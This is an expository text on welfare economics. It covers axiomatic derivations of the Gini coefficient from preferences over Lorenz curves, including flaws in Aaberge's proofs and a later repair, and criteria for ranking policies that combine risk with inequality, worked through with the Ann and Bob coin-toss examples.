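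Hippeläinen presents this as a drawback that comes with measuring stratification, since a transfer that makes a group more homogeneous can also sharpen its boundary with the next group. Measuring stratification is a reasonable aim, but an index with q above 1 then measures both stratification and inequality, so a higher value need not mean that incomes are more unequal.

At q = 1 the index respects Lorenz dominance, but it depends only on the slopes at the two ends of the curve, which are the lowest and highest incomes, each divided by the mean. A progressive transfer between two people in the middle of the distribution therefore does not change it.

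## Deriving the Gini index from axioms about Lorenz curves

The argument about copied populations gives no reason to prefer the ordinary Gini coefficient to the other single-parameter Ginis. Aaberge proposed a reason in 1993. He placed conditions on preferences over Lorenz curves, similar to the conditions on preferences over lotteries from which decision theorists derive expected utility, and concluded that only the Gini ranking meets them all. His conclusion is correct, but his proof is not. Two of his three theorems fail as stated, and the third had no valid proof from axioms of this kind alone until *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (Wei, October 2026) supplied one.

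### Five axioms

An average of two Lorenz curves is another Lorenz curve, just as a mixture of two lotteries is another lottery. Aaberge considers someone who ranks the curves themselves, whatever mean incomes lie behind them. He assumes:

1. **Order.** The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. **Dominance.** If L₁ is nowhere below L₂, then L₁ is at least as good.
3. **Continuity.** If curves that are all at least as good as L approach a limit, the limit is at least as good as L, and likewise for curves that are no better than L. The distance between two curves is the average vertical gap between them.
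4. **Independence.** If L₁ is at least as good as L₂, then aL₁ + (1 − a)L₃ is at least as good as aL₂ + (1 − a)L₃, for every L₃ and every a between 0 and 1.
5. **Dual independence.** The same holds for averages of the inverse curves. The inverse curve L⁻¹(s) gives the fraction of the population, counted from the poorest up, that holds a share s of total income.

Independence averages two curves vertically, and dual independence averages them horizontally. The Gini coefficient meets both conditions because the area between the curve and the diagonal is the same whichever way we slice it:

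G = 2 ∫₀¹ (p − L(p)) dp = 2 ∫₀¹ (L⁻¹(s) − s) ds.

Under either kind of averaging, the Gini coefficient of the mixture is the average of the two Gini coefficients. Mixing each of two curves with the same third curve therefore cannot reverse their order.

### A tax and a merger

Aaberge interprets independence through a tax reform. Everyone pays a proportion 1 − a of their income in tax, and the government returns all the revenue in fixed shares by rank, described by L₃. Mean income does not change, and the Lorenz curve moves from L to aL + (1 − a)L₃. For example, a 20 per cent tax returned in equal payments of 1.4 turns A = (1, 6, 8, 13) into (2.2, 6.2, 7.8, 11.8) and C = (3, 4, 7, 14) into (3.8, 4.6, 7, 12.6). Independence requires that someone who finds C at least as good as A before the reform still does so afterwards.

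The axiom covers only payment patterns that are Lorenz curves, so payments cannot fall as rank rises. Equal payments are therefore the most progressive pattern it covers, and means-tested benefits are left out. The axiom still excludes many familiar rankings. The person who values income by its square root violates it, since she preferred C to A, but averaging both lists with (10, 10, 10, 100) reversed her preference.

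Dual independence concerns merging populations. Suppose two populations are the same size. For each share s, the poorest people in each population who together hold that share of its income form the bottom group of the merged population. This group's fraction of the merged population is the average of the two original groups' fractions. To produce exactly the curve that these averages define, people at the same point in the two income orders must also pool their incomes and divide them equally. If they kept their own incomes, the merged population would usually be more unequal. The operation is well defined, but it is harder to recognise as a policy than the tax reform.

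### Three theorems

Aaberge's first theorem states that a ranking satisfies axioms 1 to 4 exactly when it ranks curves by

V(L) = ∫₀¹ w(p) dL(p),

where the weight w is a continuous function that never rises with rank. This is a rank-weighted average of incomes, each divided by the mean, so for distributions with equal means it agrees with Yaari's formula. The weights 2(1 − p) give 1 − G, and δ(1 − p)^(δ−1) gives the other single-parameter Ginis.

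The second theorem replaces independence with dual independence. The ranking then uses

V*(L) = ∫₀¹ q(L(p)) dp,

where q is continuous and never falls. The function q(s) = 2s again gives 1 − G. Aaberge was surprised that nobody seemed to have proposed other indices of this kind, and suggested q(s) = (k + 1)sᵏ. With k = 2, the index 1 − V* is 0.405 for A, 0.355 for B = (2, 6, 8, 12) and 0.425 for C. It ranks A as more equal than C, whereas the Gini coefficient ranks C as more equal.

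By the third theorem, a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when it is the Gini ranking. The published version, *Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings* (2001), keeps this result and adds axioms for the single-parameter Ginis and for an alternative family.

Societies with only two income levels show how the families differ. In an 80:20 society, the poorest 80 per cent share 20 per cent of the income equally, and the rest share the other 80 per cent equally. If the poor are a fraction p of the population and hold a share s of the income, the Gini coefficient is p − s. The single-parameter Gini with δ = 3 is (p − s)(2 − p), and Aaberge's index with k = 2 is (p − s)(1 + s). Raising s by one percentage point therefore lowers the δ = 3 index by an amount that depends only on p, and raising p by one percentage point increases the k = 2 index by an amount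 that depends only on s.

| Society | Gini | δ = 3 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 80:20 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 70:30 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50:0 after merger (25:0) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 80:20 after merger (50:20) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 50:0 after tax (50:25) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 70:30 after tax (70:50) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The δ = 3 index ranks 80:20 as more equal than 50:0. If each society merges with an equally large population in which everyone has the same income, the ranking reverses, so this index violates dual independence. The k = 2 index ranks 50:0 as more equal than 70:30. If each society taxes half of every income and divides the revenue equally among its members, the ranking reverses, so this index violates independence. The Gini coefficient halves in all four cases, so its ranking of each pair stays the same.

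### Weights that run off to infinity

The first theorem fails even for an ordinary ranking. Ranking distributions only by the income share of the poorer half of the population satisfies axioms 1 to 4. This ranking is continuous because two convex curves with a very small average gap cannot be far apart in the middle. But its weight w is 1 below the median and 0 above it, so w is not continuous.

Allowing jumps in w would deal with that case, but Wei found a more serious one, published in *Measure of Morality*. The ranking uses

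Φ(L) = ∫₀¹ L(p)/p^(3/2) dp.

Dominance holds because a higher curve never has a lower value, and independence holds because averaging two curves averages their values. The poorest fraction p never holds more than a share p of the income, so the integrand is at most 1/√p and the value is finite, at most 2. Continuity also holds, since Wei shows that two curves with an average gap of d differ in value by at most 3d^(1/4).

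To find the weight on income at each rank, integrate by parts. The function 2/√p − 2 has the derivative −1/p^(3/2) and is zero at p = 1. Its product with L(p) also vanishes as p approaches zero, because L(p) ≤ p. This leaves

Φ(L) = ∫₀¹ (2/√p − 2) dL(p).

The weight grows without limit towards the poorest person, so no continuous function on the whole interval from 0 to 1 can equal it.

Nor could a different, bounded weight produce the same ranking. Suppose a small fraction ε of the population has nothing and everyone else has the same income. Compared with complete equality, Φ falls by

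4(√ε − ε)/(1 − ε).

This is 0.36 if 1 per cent of people have nothing and 0.04 if 0.01 per cent do. The share of people with nothing is a hundred times smaller in the second case, but the loss is only about nine times smaller. With a bounded weight, the loss could be at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest weights, so it would have to shrink at least in proportion to ε. A change of scale cannot make the two patterns match, because if two functions give the same ranking and both turn averages of curves into averages of values, one is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other.

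The preference behind Φ is not especially strange. In a population of four, the average weights on the four ranks are 6, 1.31, 0.54 and 0.14, which give values of 0.72 for A, 0.93 for B and 1.04 for C. The weight on the poorest of n people is 2√n − 1 times the average weight, which is 3 times for four people and 1,999 times for a million. This multiple is finite for every finite population, though it grows without bound as n increases.

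Aaberge's proof treated Lorenz curves as a subfamily of distribution functions and applied a theorem by Peter Fishburn to them. That subfamily is too small to exclude infinite weights. If the weight at 0 is infinite, a lottery that puts positive probability on the outcome 0 has an infinite value. A Lorenz curve cannot jump at p = 0, so an infinite weight there does not make its value infinite.

The second theorem has the same defect at the other end. Wei's example ranks curves by

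Ψ(L) = ∫₀¹ dp/√(1 − L(p)).

The ranking given by q(s) = 1/√(1 − s) satisfies dual independence and the first three axioms, at least among strictly increasing curves, which have ordinary inverses. But this q grows without bound as s approaches 1, and no bounded q gives the same ranking.

### A gap in the last step

The two examples undermine the third theorem's proof, which starts from the first two theorems. They don't refute the third theorem itself, because each example satisfies only one of the two independence axioms. The proof also has a gap that would remain even if the first two theorems were true.

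Aaberge takes a ranking that satisfies all five axioms, writes it first as V and then as V*, and sets the two expressions equal. He evaluates them for a society in which a fraction a of the population has nothing and everyone else has the same income. Let P(a) be the total weight ∫₀ᵃ w(p) dp, and scale w and q so that each integrates to 1, with q(0) = 0. Then

V = (1 − P(a))/(1 − a) and V* = 1 − a.

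Equating them gives P(a) = 1 − (1 − a)², which is the total weight for the Gini coefficient.

However, two functions can give the same ranking without giving the same numbers, so we know only that V = φ(V*) for some increasing function φ. For example, if φ(x) = x², the same calculation gives P(a) = 1 − (1 − a)³, the single-parameter Gini with δ = 3. We cannot use the societies in this test to choose between the two indices, because their curves never cross and both indices therefore put them in the same order, with the smallest a first.

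Aaberge points out that w and q are each unique apart from a choice of scale and starting point. We can therefore compare two versions of V with each other, or two versions of V*, but not V with V*, even after scaling. V assigns a vertical average of curves the average of their values, and V* does the same for horizontal averages.

Without continuity, the relation between V and V* can be nonlinear. Suppose everyone has a positive income, and rank distributions by m, the lowest income divided by the mean, which is the slope of the Lorenz curve at p = 0. Averaging two curves vertically averages their values of m, while averaging them horizontally averages their values of 1/m. Among these distributions, the ranking therefore satisfies both independence axioms, with V = m and V* = −1/m, but it is not the Gini ranking. It ranks C above B, because m is 3/7 for C and 2/7 for B. A valid proof has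 to use continuity to exclude this ranking, rather than assume that V equals V*.

Aaberge (2008), *Erratum to "Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings"*, is a one-page correction to the published article. Its public record does not describe the change. Wei's October paper attributes the theorems to the 2001 article and does not cite the erratum, so it does not show whether the correction affects any of these steps.

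### The first repair

In *Measure of Morality*, Wei adds an axiom that limits the cost of a small departure from equality. Let E be the diagonal, and let d be the largest vertical gap between E and a curve L. The axiom requires some fixed curve K, worse than E, and some constant c, such that every L close enough to E is at least as good as

(1 − t)E + tK for some t no larger than cd.

Halving the departure d must therefore halve the upper limit on t. The ranking by Φ violates this requirement. Let K be the curve p², which describes incomes that rise in proportion to rank. If 1 per cent of people have nothing and the rest have equal incomes, Φ ranks the distribution level with a mixture with t = 27 per cent. If 0.01 per cent have nothing, t is still about 3 per cent. The ratio of t to d rises from 27 to 297 and keeps growing without limit as d shrinks, so no constant c is large enough.

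With this axiom, Wei proves a version of the first theorem in which w is bounded and never rises but may jump, as it does when distributions are ranked by the income share of the poorer half. The proof replaces each curve with straight segments over 2, 4, 8 and more equal intervals, finds weights for each grid, and takes the limit. The new axiom keeps the total weight bounded as the grid gets finer. A similar argument repairs the second theorem. Together, the two independence axioms then imply that w and q are straight lines, which gives the Gini ranking.

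The regularity axiom is easier to defend as a mathematical convenience than as a moral principle. Someone who thinks that leaving even a tiny group destitute is a grave loss may want the loss to shrink more slowly than the size of the group. In the later paper, Wei calls the repair "very ad hoc" and removes the axiom.

### The theorem of October 2026

The new theorem keeps the order and dominance axioms and both independence axioms. Its continuity axiom measures the distance between two curves by their largest vertical gap, whereas Aaberge's uses the average gap. Curves with a small largest gap also have a small average gap, so the new continuity axiom is weaker than Aaberge's. Wei also assumes that the person is not indifferent among all curves. Aaberge's axioms allow complete indifference, which the Gini coefficient cannot represent. Wei proves from these assumptions alone that the person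 must rank Lorenz curves by the area under them, and therefore by the Gini coefficient.

Before giving the general proof, Wei explains why rankings like Φ cannot satisfy both independence axioms. Consider any ranking by ∫ h(p)L(p) dp, where h is smooth and positive and may be unbounded near zero. We can rewrite the integral in horizontal slices. The slice at height s runs from L⁻¹(s) to 1, so

∫₀¹ h(p)L(p) dp = ∫₀¹ H(L⁻¹(s)) ds, where H(z) = ∫_z¹ h(p) dp.

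If the ranking also satisfies dual independence, some other function must represent it and turn averages of inverse curves into averages of values. Now take a smooth inverse curve and add two small bumps at separate places, one of size x and the other of size y. Either size can be negative, and both are small enough to leave a valid curve. The second function then has the form

a₀ + a₁x + a₂y.

Combinations of x and y that are equally good must therefore lie on parallel straight lines, unless all of them are equally good.

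The bumps affect different slices of the integral, so the value is a constant plus a function of x and a function of y. If H is curved anywhere, we can put both bumps where it bends in the same direction. Both functions then bend in that direction too, so equally good combinations of x and y lie on curves, as they do for x² + y², which contradicts the straight lines that dual independence requires. H must therefore be straight, which makes h constant and leaves only the area under the Lorenz curve. For Φ, H(z) = 2/√z − 2 is curved everywhere, so Φ violates dual independence.

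Two bumps are needed because, if only x varies, any increasing function of x gives the same ranking. A bend in the value could then come from the choice of numerical scale, as with φ in Aaberge's last step. With two bumps, no change of scale can straighten the person's indifference curves.

The general proof does not assume that the ranking is an integral. Each independence axiom supplies a function that represents the ranking, and the proof assumes only that an increasing map links the two. It then looks at curves close to equality, E − tg, where t is small and g is a smooth function that is zero at both ends. The inverse of such a curve is

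E + tg + t²gg′ + terms of order t³.

By the first function, the loss compared with equality is tT(g), where T is linear. By the second, it is t·M(g) + t²·M(gg′) plus smaller terms, where M is also linear. Two curves with the same loss by the first function must have the same loss by the second, whatever map links them. Comparing the terms in t shows that M and T are equal, once both have the same scale. Comparing the terms in t² then gives

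T(gg′) = b·T(g)²,

with the same constant b for every g.

Only three kinds of T satisfy this equation and never give a negative value to a non-negative g. The first is the area under g, for which b is zero because ∫gg′ dp is half the change in g² between two points where g is zero. Each of the other two depends only on the slope of g at one end, and they correspond to ranking distributions by the lowest or the highest income relative to the mean.

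Continuity excludes the two slopes, leaving only the area. Suppose one person in a million has half the mean income and everyone else has an equal income slightly above the mean. The Lorenz curve is then never more than 0.0000005 below the diagonal. Shrinking the poor group further brings the curve as close to the diagonal as we like, but the lowest income stays at half the mean, so a ranking by the lowest income is discontinuous at equality. Smooth curves can approximate every Lorenz curve, which extends the result to those with corners, such as the curves for A, B and C.

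### Judgements the axioms already contain

Wei says that the dominance axiom already contains the moral judgement, and does not claim to derive egalitarianism from rationality. Someone who always prefers the distribution with the larger Gini coefficient satisfies order, continuity and both independence axioms, but violates dominance, the only axiom that makes the higher curve better.

Accepting the independence axioms means making judgements beyond respect for dominance. Many rankings respect dominance, but only one also satisfies these axioms, and it ranks distributions on which inequality-averse people disagree. Anyone who prefers C to B, as a person with logarithmic utility does, must reject at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

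She can reasonably reject independence. When a coin decides between two lotteries, only one of them is played, so the prizes in one need not affect the value of the prizes in the other. Under the tax reform, however, each person receives both her remaining income and the transfer. If C is better than A because its poorest person is less deprived, an equal payment to everyone can make that advantage less important. The usual argument for independence therefore does not apply to income distributions, even though the axiom takes its form from the one for lotteries.

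Defining preferences over Lorenz curves is also an assumption. It excludes Kolm's absolute view before any axiom applies. It also discards the total, which matters when comparing distributions with different means, such as B and D = (2, 7, 7, 16).

Aaberge reintroduces the mean by measuring welfare as μ(1 − J), where J is the inequality index. When J is the Gini coefficient, this is Sheshinski's formula, which ranks D above B. The axioms about Lorenz curves do not require this formula. Replacing μ with its cube root leaves the ranking of Lorenz curves unchanged but gives 1.37 for B and 1.34 for D, so B ranks above D even though D dominates B by the generalised Lorenz criterion. To justify multiplying by μ itself, we need a further assumption about how much total income a society should give up for a more equal distribution.

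## Ranking policies that combine risk with inequality

A list of numbers can describe a population or a lottery, but not both at once. Many policies, such as trade agreements and flood barriers, affect a population in ways that depend on unpredictable events. To describe one, we need a table of each person's outcome in each possible state of the world.

In a small example, two people, Ann and Bob, face two equally likely states, heads and tails. The numbers are utilities that we can compare between people, and each person ranks their own prospects by expected value.

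| | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Fate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair Lottery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed Winner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Three ways to draw the curves

An ex ante criterion ranks policies by people's prospects before the coin lands. Shared Fate and Fair Lottery both give Ann and Bob an expected utility of ½, so the Lorenz curve of expected utilities is the diagonal. Under Fixed Winner the expected utilities are 1 and 0, so the curve stays at zero for the first half of the population. The ex ante criterion therefore ranks Fixed Winner last and the other two policies equally.

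An ex post criterion ranks policies by the distributions that can result. Under Fair Lottery and Fixed Winner, one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 however the coin lands, whereas under Shared Fate they end up equal. We need generalised Lorenz curves because ordinary ones are undefined when both people have 0 and there is no total to divide into shares. Shared Fate has the higher generalised curve after heads and the lower one after tails. When we average each policy's curves over the two states, Shared Fate has a height of ¼ at the middle rank and ½ at the top, while the other two policies have heights of 0 and ½. The ex post comparison therefore ranks Shared Fate first and the other two equally.

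We could also pool all four outcomes, as if Ann after heads and Ann after tails were different people. Every policy then gives the list (0, 0, 1, 1), so the three curves coincide.

A common ex post criterion implicitly pools outcomes across people and states. It averages φ(u) over people in each state, where φ is a concave function that expresses aversion to inequality, and then takes the expected value over states. Both steps are averages, so their order does not matter and the result depends only on the pooled list. The criterion therefore treats the three policies as equally good, whatever φ is. Fleurbaey discusses it as the standard form of ex post egalitarianism in *Assessing risky social situations* (working paper 2009, journal version 2010). He counts Adler and Sanchirico (2006), whose *Inequality and Uncertainty* named the "ex ante/ex post" problem, among the advocates of the ex post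 approach.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In the early 1950s, welfare economists mostly treated the consequences of a policy as known. Mongin and Pivato (2018) see this assumption in the natural reading of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, and they present John Harsanyi as the exception. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His aggregation theorem assumes that:

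1. each person i ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ;
2. society ranks them by the expected value of a function w;
3. society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, and prefers one whenever everyone does (the Pareto principle).

It follows that w is a constant plus a weighted sum of the uᵢ.

To see why, note that by the Pareto principle the social value of a lottery can depend only on the list U of individual expected utilities. Call this dependence V(U). Now let chance choose between lotteries p and q, with probability a for p. Every expected utility of the mixture, individual or social, is the same weighted average of its values for p and q, so

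V(aU(p) + (1 − a)U(q)) = aV(U(p)) + (1 − a)V(U(q)).

Only a constant plus a weighted sum has this property. If Ann and Bob have equal weights, all three policies are worth the same.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as a justification of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, read it as evidence of a conflict between rationality, respect for people's preferences and equity. When the outcomes are incomes, for example, the theorem can imply that a transfer away from equality is an improvement. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her income, Bob's is his income, and both have an income of 1. A little extra income adds about half as much to Ann's utility as to Bob's, so with equal weights the sum rises if Ann gives Bob a little money. If they have the same utility function, such transfers no longer raise the sum, but society's aversion to inequality must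 then match their aversion to risk.

### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Fair Lottery is better than Fixed Winner because it gives Bob a chance. An impartial observer who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions cannot agree, because she finds a policy under which Ann always wins as good as one under which Bob always wins. Fair Lottery is a coin toss between these two policies, and under expected utility a coin toss between equally good options is as good as either. Diamond accepted that reasoning for a person choosing for herself. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, quotes his reason for rejecting it in social choice: "society is also interested in the process of choice."

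John Broome replied that if fairness matters, losing a fair lottery is a different outcome from never having had a chance. Bob's utility of 0 under Fair Lottery should then be a little higher, perhaps 0.1, so Fair Lottery has the higher total utility without any change to Harsanyi's theorem. This reply is consistent, but it means we can't use the theorem to rank the policies until we decide how much a fair chance is worth.

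Another reply is that Diamond's argument seems to recommend tossing again if Ann wins, since the situation has then become Fixed Winner, and again after that. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered in 1992 that decisions can depend on the past. Bob has had his chance, so fairness does not require another toss.

Harsanyi thought that egalitarians were wrong to attack the rationality conditions. He argued that anyone who thinks summing utilities allows too much inequality should instead reject the link between social and individual preferences. Ex post egalitarians do this, while ex ante egalitarians follow Diamond.

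### Certain to be worse, or worse for everyone

A fourth option, which gives Ann and Bob 0.4 each for certain, shows what each side gives up. We can compare it with an unequal outcome using the equally distributed equivalent from the section on indices. The distribution (1, 0) is as good as ¼ for each person, whether we use the square root as φ or the ordinary Gini weights.

The ex ante criterion ranks Fair Lottery above the certain 0.4 because both people expect ½. But whichever way the coin lands, the resulting distribution is worth ¼ by the same criterion, which is less than 0.4. The ranking therefore violates dominance across states, the principle that a policy is better if its outcome is better in every state.

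Fleurbaey gives a less artificial example. Suppose climate change will either help high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse, and either result is much worse than no change. If everyone has a fair chance of being on the winning side, an ex ante criterion can count the change as harmless. Broome's reply to Diamond, that an unequal outcome is less bad when everyone had a chance, is plausible for a lottery designed to be fair, but less so for climate change.

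The ex post criterion has the opposite problem. It ranks the certain 0.4 above Fair Lottery, although both Ann and Bob would choose the lottery. Fleurbaey defends this ranking on the grounds that the observer already knows that one person will have 1 and the other 0, and the result of the coin toss would tell her only who gets which. Ann and Bob both prefer the lottery because neither knows who will lose, and whoever lost would prefer 0.4 once they knew.

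Bovens offers a different defence. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued that a planner has strong reason to follow the judgements of fully informed, rational people about their own risks. Bovens replies that a planner may reasonably be more cautious with other people's prospects than those people would be, because it is harder to accept a loss after gambling on someone else's behalf.

The two defences differ on Shared Fate. Both people again prefer it to the certain 0.4, but no inequality can arise and the observer knows no more than they do. The standard ex post criterion still chooses the certain option, since the average square root is 0.5 for Shared Fate and 0.63 for 0.4. Bovens's argument could permit that choice, but Fleurbaey's cannot, and Fleurbaey regards the choice as unjustified paternalism.

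The conflict also appears in markets. *Fairness under Uncertainty* (Gajdos and Tallon, 2002) shows that there may be no allocation that is both efficient ex ante and free of envy ex post. For example, suppose total income will be 2 or 6 with equal probability, and that Ann values income by its square root while Bob cares only about his expected income. To avoid envy ex post, they must split the total equally, so each receives 1 or 3. Both would prefer that Ann receive 1.9 for certain and Bob take the remaining 0.1 or 4.1. Ann gives up a risky income worth only 1.87 to her, and Bob's expected income rises from 2 to 2.1. But Bob will envy Ann after a bad year, and Ann will envy Bob after a good one. Gajdos and Tallon find that the two requirements are compatible when individuals face risk but the economy as a whole does not.

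Everyone in these examples accepts the same probabilities. If Ann were 90 per cent sure of heads and Bob 90 per cent sure of tails, each would expect 0.9 from Fair Lottery and prefer it even to getting 0.8 for certain. They cannot both be right about the coin, so their shared preference is a weak reason to choose the lottery.

### Mixing the two evaluations

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, proposed a family of criteria that can take both kinds of inequality into account. One member averages the Gini coefficient of expected incomes with the expected Gini coefficient. In terms of welfare, with a weight of a between 0 and 1 on the ex ante part, it becomes

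a × (Gini welfare of expected utilities) + (1 − a) × (expected Gini welfare).

Shared Fate is worth ½ both ex ante and ex post, and Fixed Winner is worth ¼ on both. Fair Lottery is worth ½ ex ante and ¼ ex post, so its value is ¼ + a/4. Every mixture therefore ranks Shared Fate first, Fair Lottery second and Fixed Winner third.

Their general family consists of min-of-means rankings, which use several sets of weights on the entries of the table and value a policy by its lowest weighted average. Gini welfare for two people has this form, since it uses the weights ¾ and ¼ in whichever order gives the lower result. A mixture of two min-of-means rankings is also a min-of-means ranking, because we can average each set of weights for the first with each set for the second.

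Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, asked why anyone should mix the evaluations at all. They assume a complete, transitive and continuous ranking with four further properties:

- **Monotonicity.** A policy is better if it gives everyone more in every state.
- **Joint dominance.** A policy is at least as good if every state's distribution and every person's prospect are at least as good. It is better if, in addition, any of these is strictly better.
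- **Conditional dominance.** If each person's income is a fixed personal amount multiplied by a common shock, a better shock makes a better policy.
- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying all incomes by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

They prove that a policy's value must then lie strictly between its ex ante and ex post evaluations whenever the two differ. Fair Lottery illustrates the proof. Giving each person ½ for certain is better than Fair Lottery, because each person's prospect is equally good and the distribution in each state is better. Giving each person ¼ for certain is worse than Fair Lottery, because the distribution in each state is equally good but both people's prospects are worse. The value of Fair Lottery is therefore above ¼, its ex post evaluation, and below ½, its ex ante evaluation.

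These axioms allow the planner to be averse to risk as well as inequality, so the order of the three policies can vary. If she puts a weight of 0.8 on the worse state, Shared Fate is worth 0.2, Fixed Winner is still worth ¼, and Fair Lottery lies between them. Gajdos and Maurin show that when the planner treats people and states symmetrically, the only possible rankings are this order, its reverse and a three-way tie.

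In one of their examples, two equally large sectors each pay $1,000 a month. Free trade would change pay in only one sector, to $1,500 if foreign demand is strong or $600 if it is weak. If the two cases are equally likely, trade has a Gini welfare of $1,012.50 ex ante and $912.50 ex post. A planner who takes a weighted average of the two approves of trade only if the ex ante value has a weight above 87.5 per cent. The basic axioms do not fix this weight and even allow it to vary from one policy to another. Under two further axioms, symmetry and the requirement that adding the same amount to every income leaves the ranking unchanged, the weight must be one half, so the planner rejects trade.

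Fleurbaey objects that mixing the two approaches combines the drawbacks of both. With equal weights, Fair Lottery is worth 0.375. The planner therefore ranks it below a certain 0.4 for each person, although both people prefer the lottery. The planner also ranks it above a certain 0.3 for each, although one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 in either state, a distribution worth only 0.25. These rankings are consistent with the dominance axiom of Gajdos and Maurin, which applies only when the two kinds of comparison agree. That restriction makes the axiom easy to accept, but it also means that the axiom gives little protection against such results.

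### Four ways to be badly off

Bovens starts from people's reasons for concern instead of general axioms. Suppose one person will have 20 and another 2 with a probability of 30 per cent, and that otherwise they will have 1 and 4. The average is 5.05, slightly more than a certain 5 for each, but a planner could still prefer the certain option for four reasons:

- One person will be much worse off than the other in either state.
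- Each person may end up with much less than in the other state.
- Society as a whole may end up badly off, with an average of 2.5 instead of 11.
- One person expects only 3.4, while the other expects 6.7.

Bovens gives each concern a parameter that measures its strength. At a strength of one third, his formula uses the square root. For a planner with only one concern, the three policies then have these values:

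| Concern | Shared Fate | Fair Lottery | Fixed Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality within each state | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risk to each person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Risk to the social average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inequality of expectations | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The orders are the same at any positive strength. For a planner with several concerns, Bovens calculates an ex post value from the two concerns that compare outcomes within and between states, and an ex ante value from the two that compare personal prospects. He then averages these values, weighting each by the strength of the concerns behind it. If the planner cares only about inequality within states and inequality of expectations, and equally about both, the policies are worth 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25, as in the equal mixture of Gini evaluations. If all four concerns are equally strong, each policy is worth 0.25, because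 applying the same square-root formula to people and to states is equivalent to applying it to the pooled list.

The method can also be used in reverse, to work out which concerns could explain a planner's rankings. It is therefore more useful for describing disagreements than for settling them. Bovens does not think one set of weights is right for every case, and expects the weights for organ transplants to differ from those for other policies.

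Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, derive a more specific formula, which applies a generalised Gini to expected allocations and adds a quadratic term for the correlation between people's outcomes. The added term can favour what they call "shared destiny". Bovens reports that they illustrate their ranking with a mother who has something to divide between two children. Her first choice is to give each child half, followed by Shared Fate, which avoids envy, then Fair Lottery, and then Fixed Winner.

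### Expected equally distributed equivalents

Fleurbaey looks for a criterion that avoids the problems of both approaches without mixing them. He assumes dominance across states and two limited versions of the Pareto principle. One applies when there is no risk. The other applies when everyone is equal in every state, so that the whole population resembles one person taking a gamble. If the ranking is also continuous, it must use

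Σₛ πₛ e(uₛ),

where πₛ is the probability of state s and e(uₛ) is the equally distributed equivalent of the utilities in that state.

The proof first replaces the distribution in each state with its equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, the new prospect is as good as the old one. Everyone now faces the same risk, so the limited Pareto principle ranks these new prospects by expected utility.

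With the square root as φ, Shared Fate is worth ½ and the other two policies are each worth ¼. Shared Fate therefore ranks above the certain 0.4, as Ann and Bob prefer, while Fair Lottery ranks below it. The criterion overrides their shared preference only when the gamble creates inequality. It does not satisfy Diamond, because it ranks Fair Lottery and Fixed Winner equally. Fleurbaey assumes that the utilities already include whatever value a fair chance has, and leaves measuring that value to later work.

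Correlation between people's risks now matters. Let 1 stand for survival and 0 for death, and suppose a hazard gives Ann and Bob each a 50 per cent chance of dying. The prospect is worth 0.25 if exactly one of them will die, 0.375 if their risks are independent, and 0.5 if they live or die together. The expected number of deaths is one in each case, but preventing the hazard is most urgent in the first, where a death is certain. Many people would rather give priority to preventing a disaster that could kill everyone. Fleurbaey thinks this intuition comes from concern for the generations who would never be born, and that a planner should count them in the population from the start. Bovens's concern for the social average is a rival explanation, because people with that concern mind a collective loss for its own sake.

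The square-root version respects people's risk preferences only when everyone is equal in every state. Fleurbaey also describes a family of criteria that respect them whenever nobody changes rank between states. Each criterion is a weighted sum of the expected utility of whoever is worst off in each state, that of whoever is second worst off, and so on, with fixed weights. Suppose the weights never increase from worse-off to better-off ranks. Then one policy ranks at least as high as another under all such weights exactly when its generalised Lorenz curve, averaged over states, is nowhere below the other's. This is the ex post comparison that put Shared Fate first.

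The approaches above use one measure of utility both to compare people and to evaluate their risks. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) separate the two tasks, so that people with the same well-being can differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose society maximises expected utility, respects unanimous preferences over both riskless prospects and equal risks, and does not let attitudes to risk affect its ranking of riskless outcomes. Under mild further assumptions, it must then judge riskless outcomes by the worst-off person alone. They apply this approach to climate catastrophes and find that society should be willing to pay even more than a utilitarian would to prevent a catastrophe that would leave people worse off than the present generation, but less to prevent one that would not.

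### People whom the risk does not touch

Fleurbaey's approach also has a drawback. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 2 for certain, and Ann can exchange hers for an even chance of 4.05 or 0.05. Her expected utility rises to 2.05 and Bob's stays the same, so it seems that Ann's preference should decide. Another gamble offers an even chance that both get 2.95 or both get 0.95. Each expects only 1.95 from it, so both prefer the certain 2. If Ann's exchange is better than the certain 2, it must also be better than the shared gamble.

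In each state, however, the shared gamble gives the better distribution. With the square root as φ, its distributions are worth 2.95 and 0.95, while those after Ann's exchange are worth 2.94 and 0.67. By dominance, the shared gamble is therefore at least as good. With smaller differences, the same contradiction arises for any aversion to inequality, however slight. Fleurbaey proves that someone who accepts dominance, and lets a group decide about an equal risk that affects only its members, must rank policies by a weighted sum of expected utilities. Harsanyi reached the same conclusion, but Fleurbaey's assumptions are much weaker because society need not maximise expected utility and the Pareto principle covers far fewer cases.

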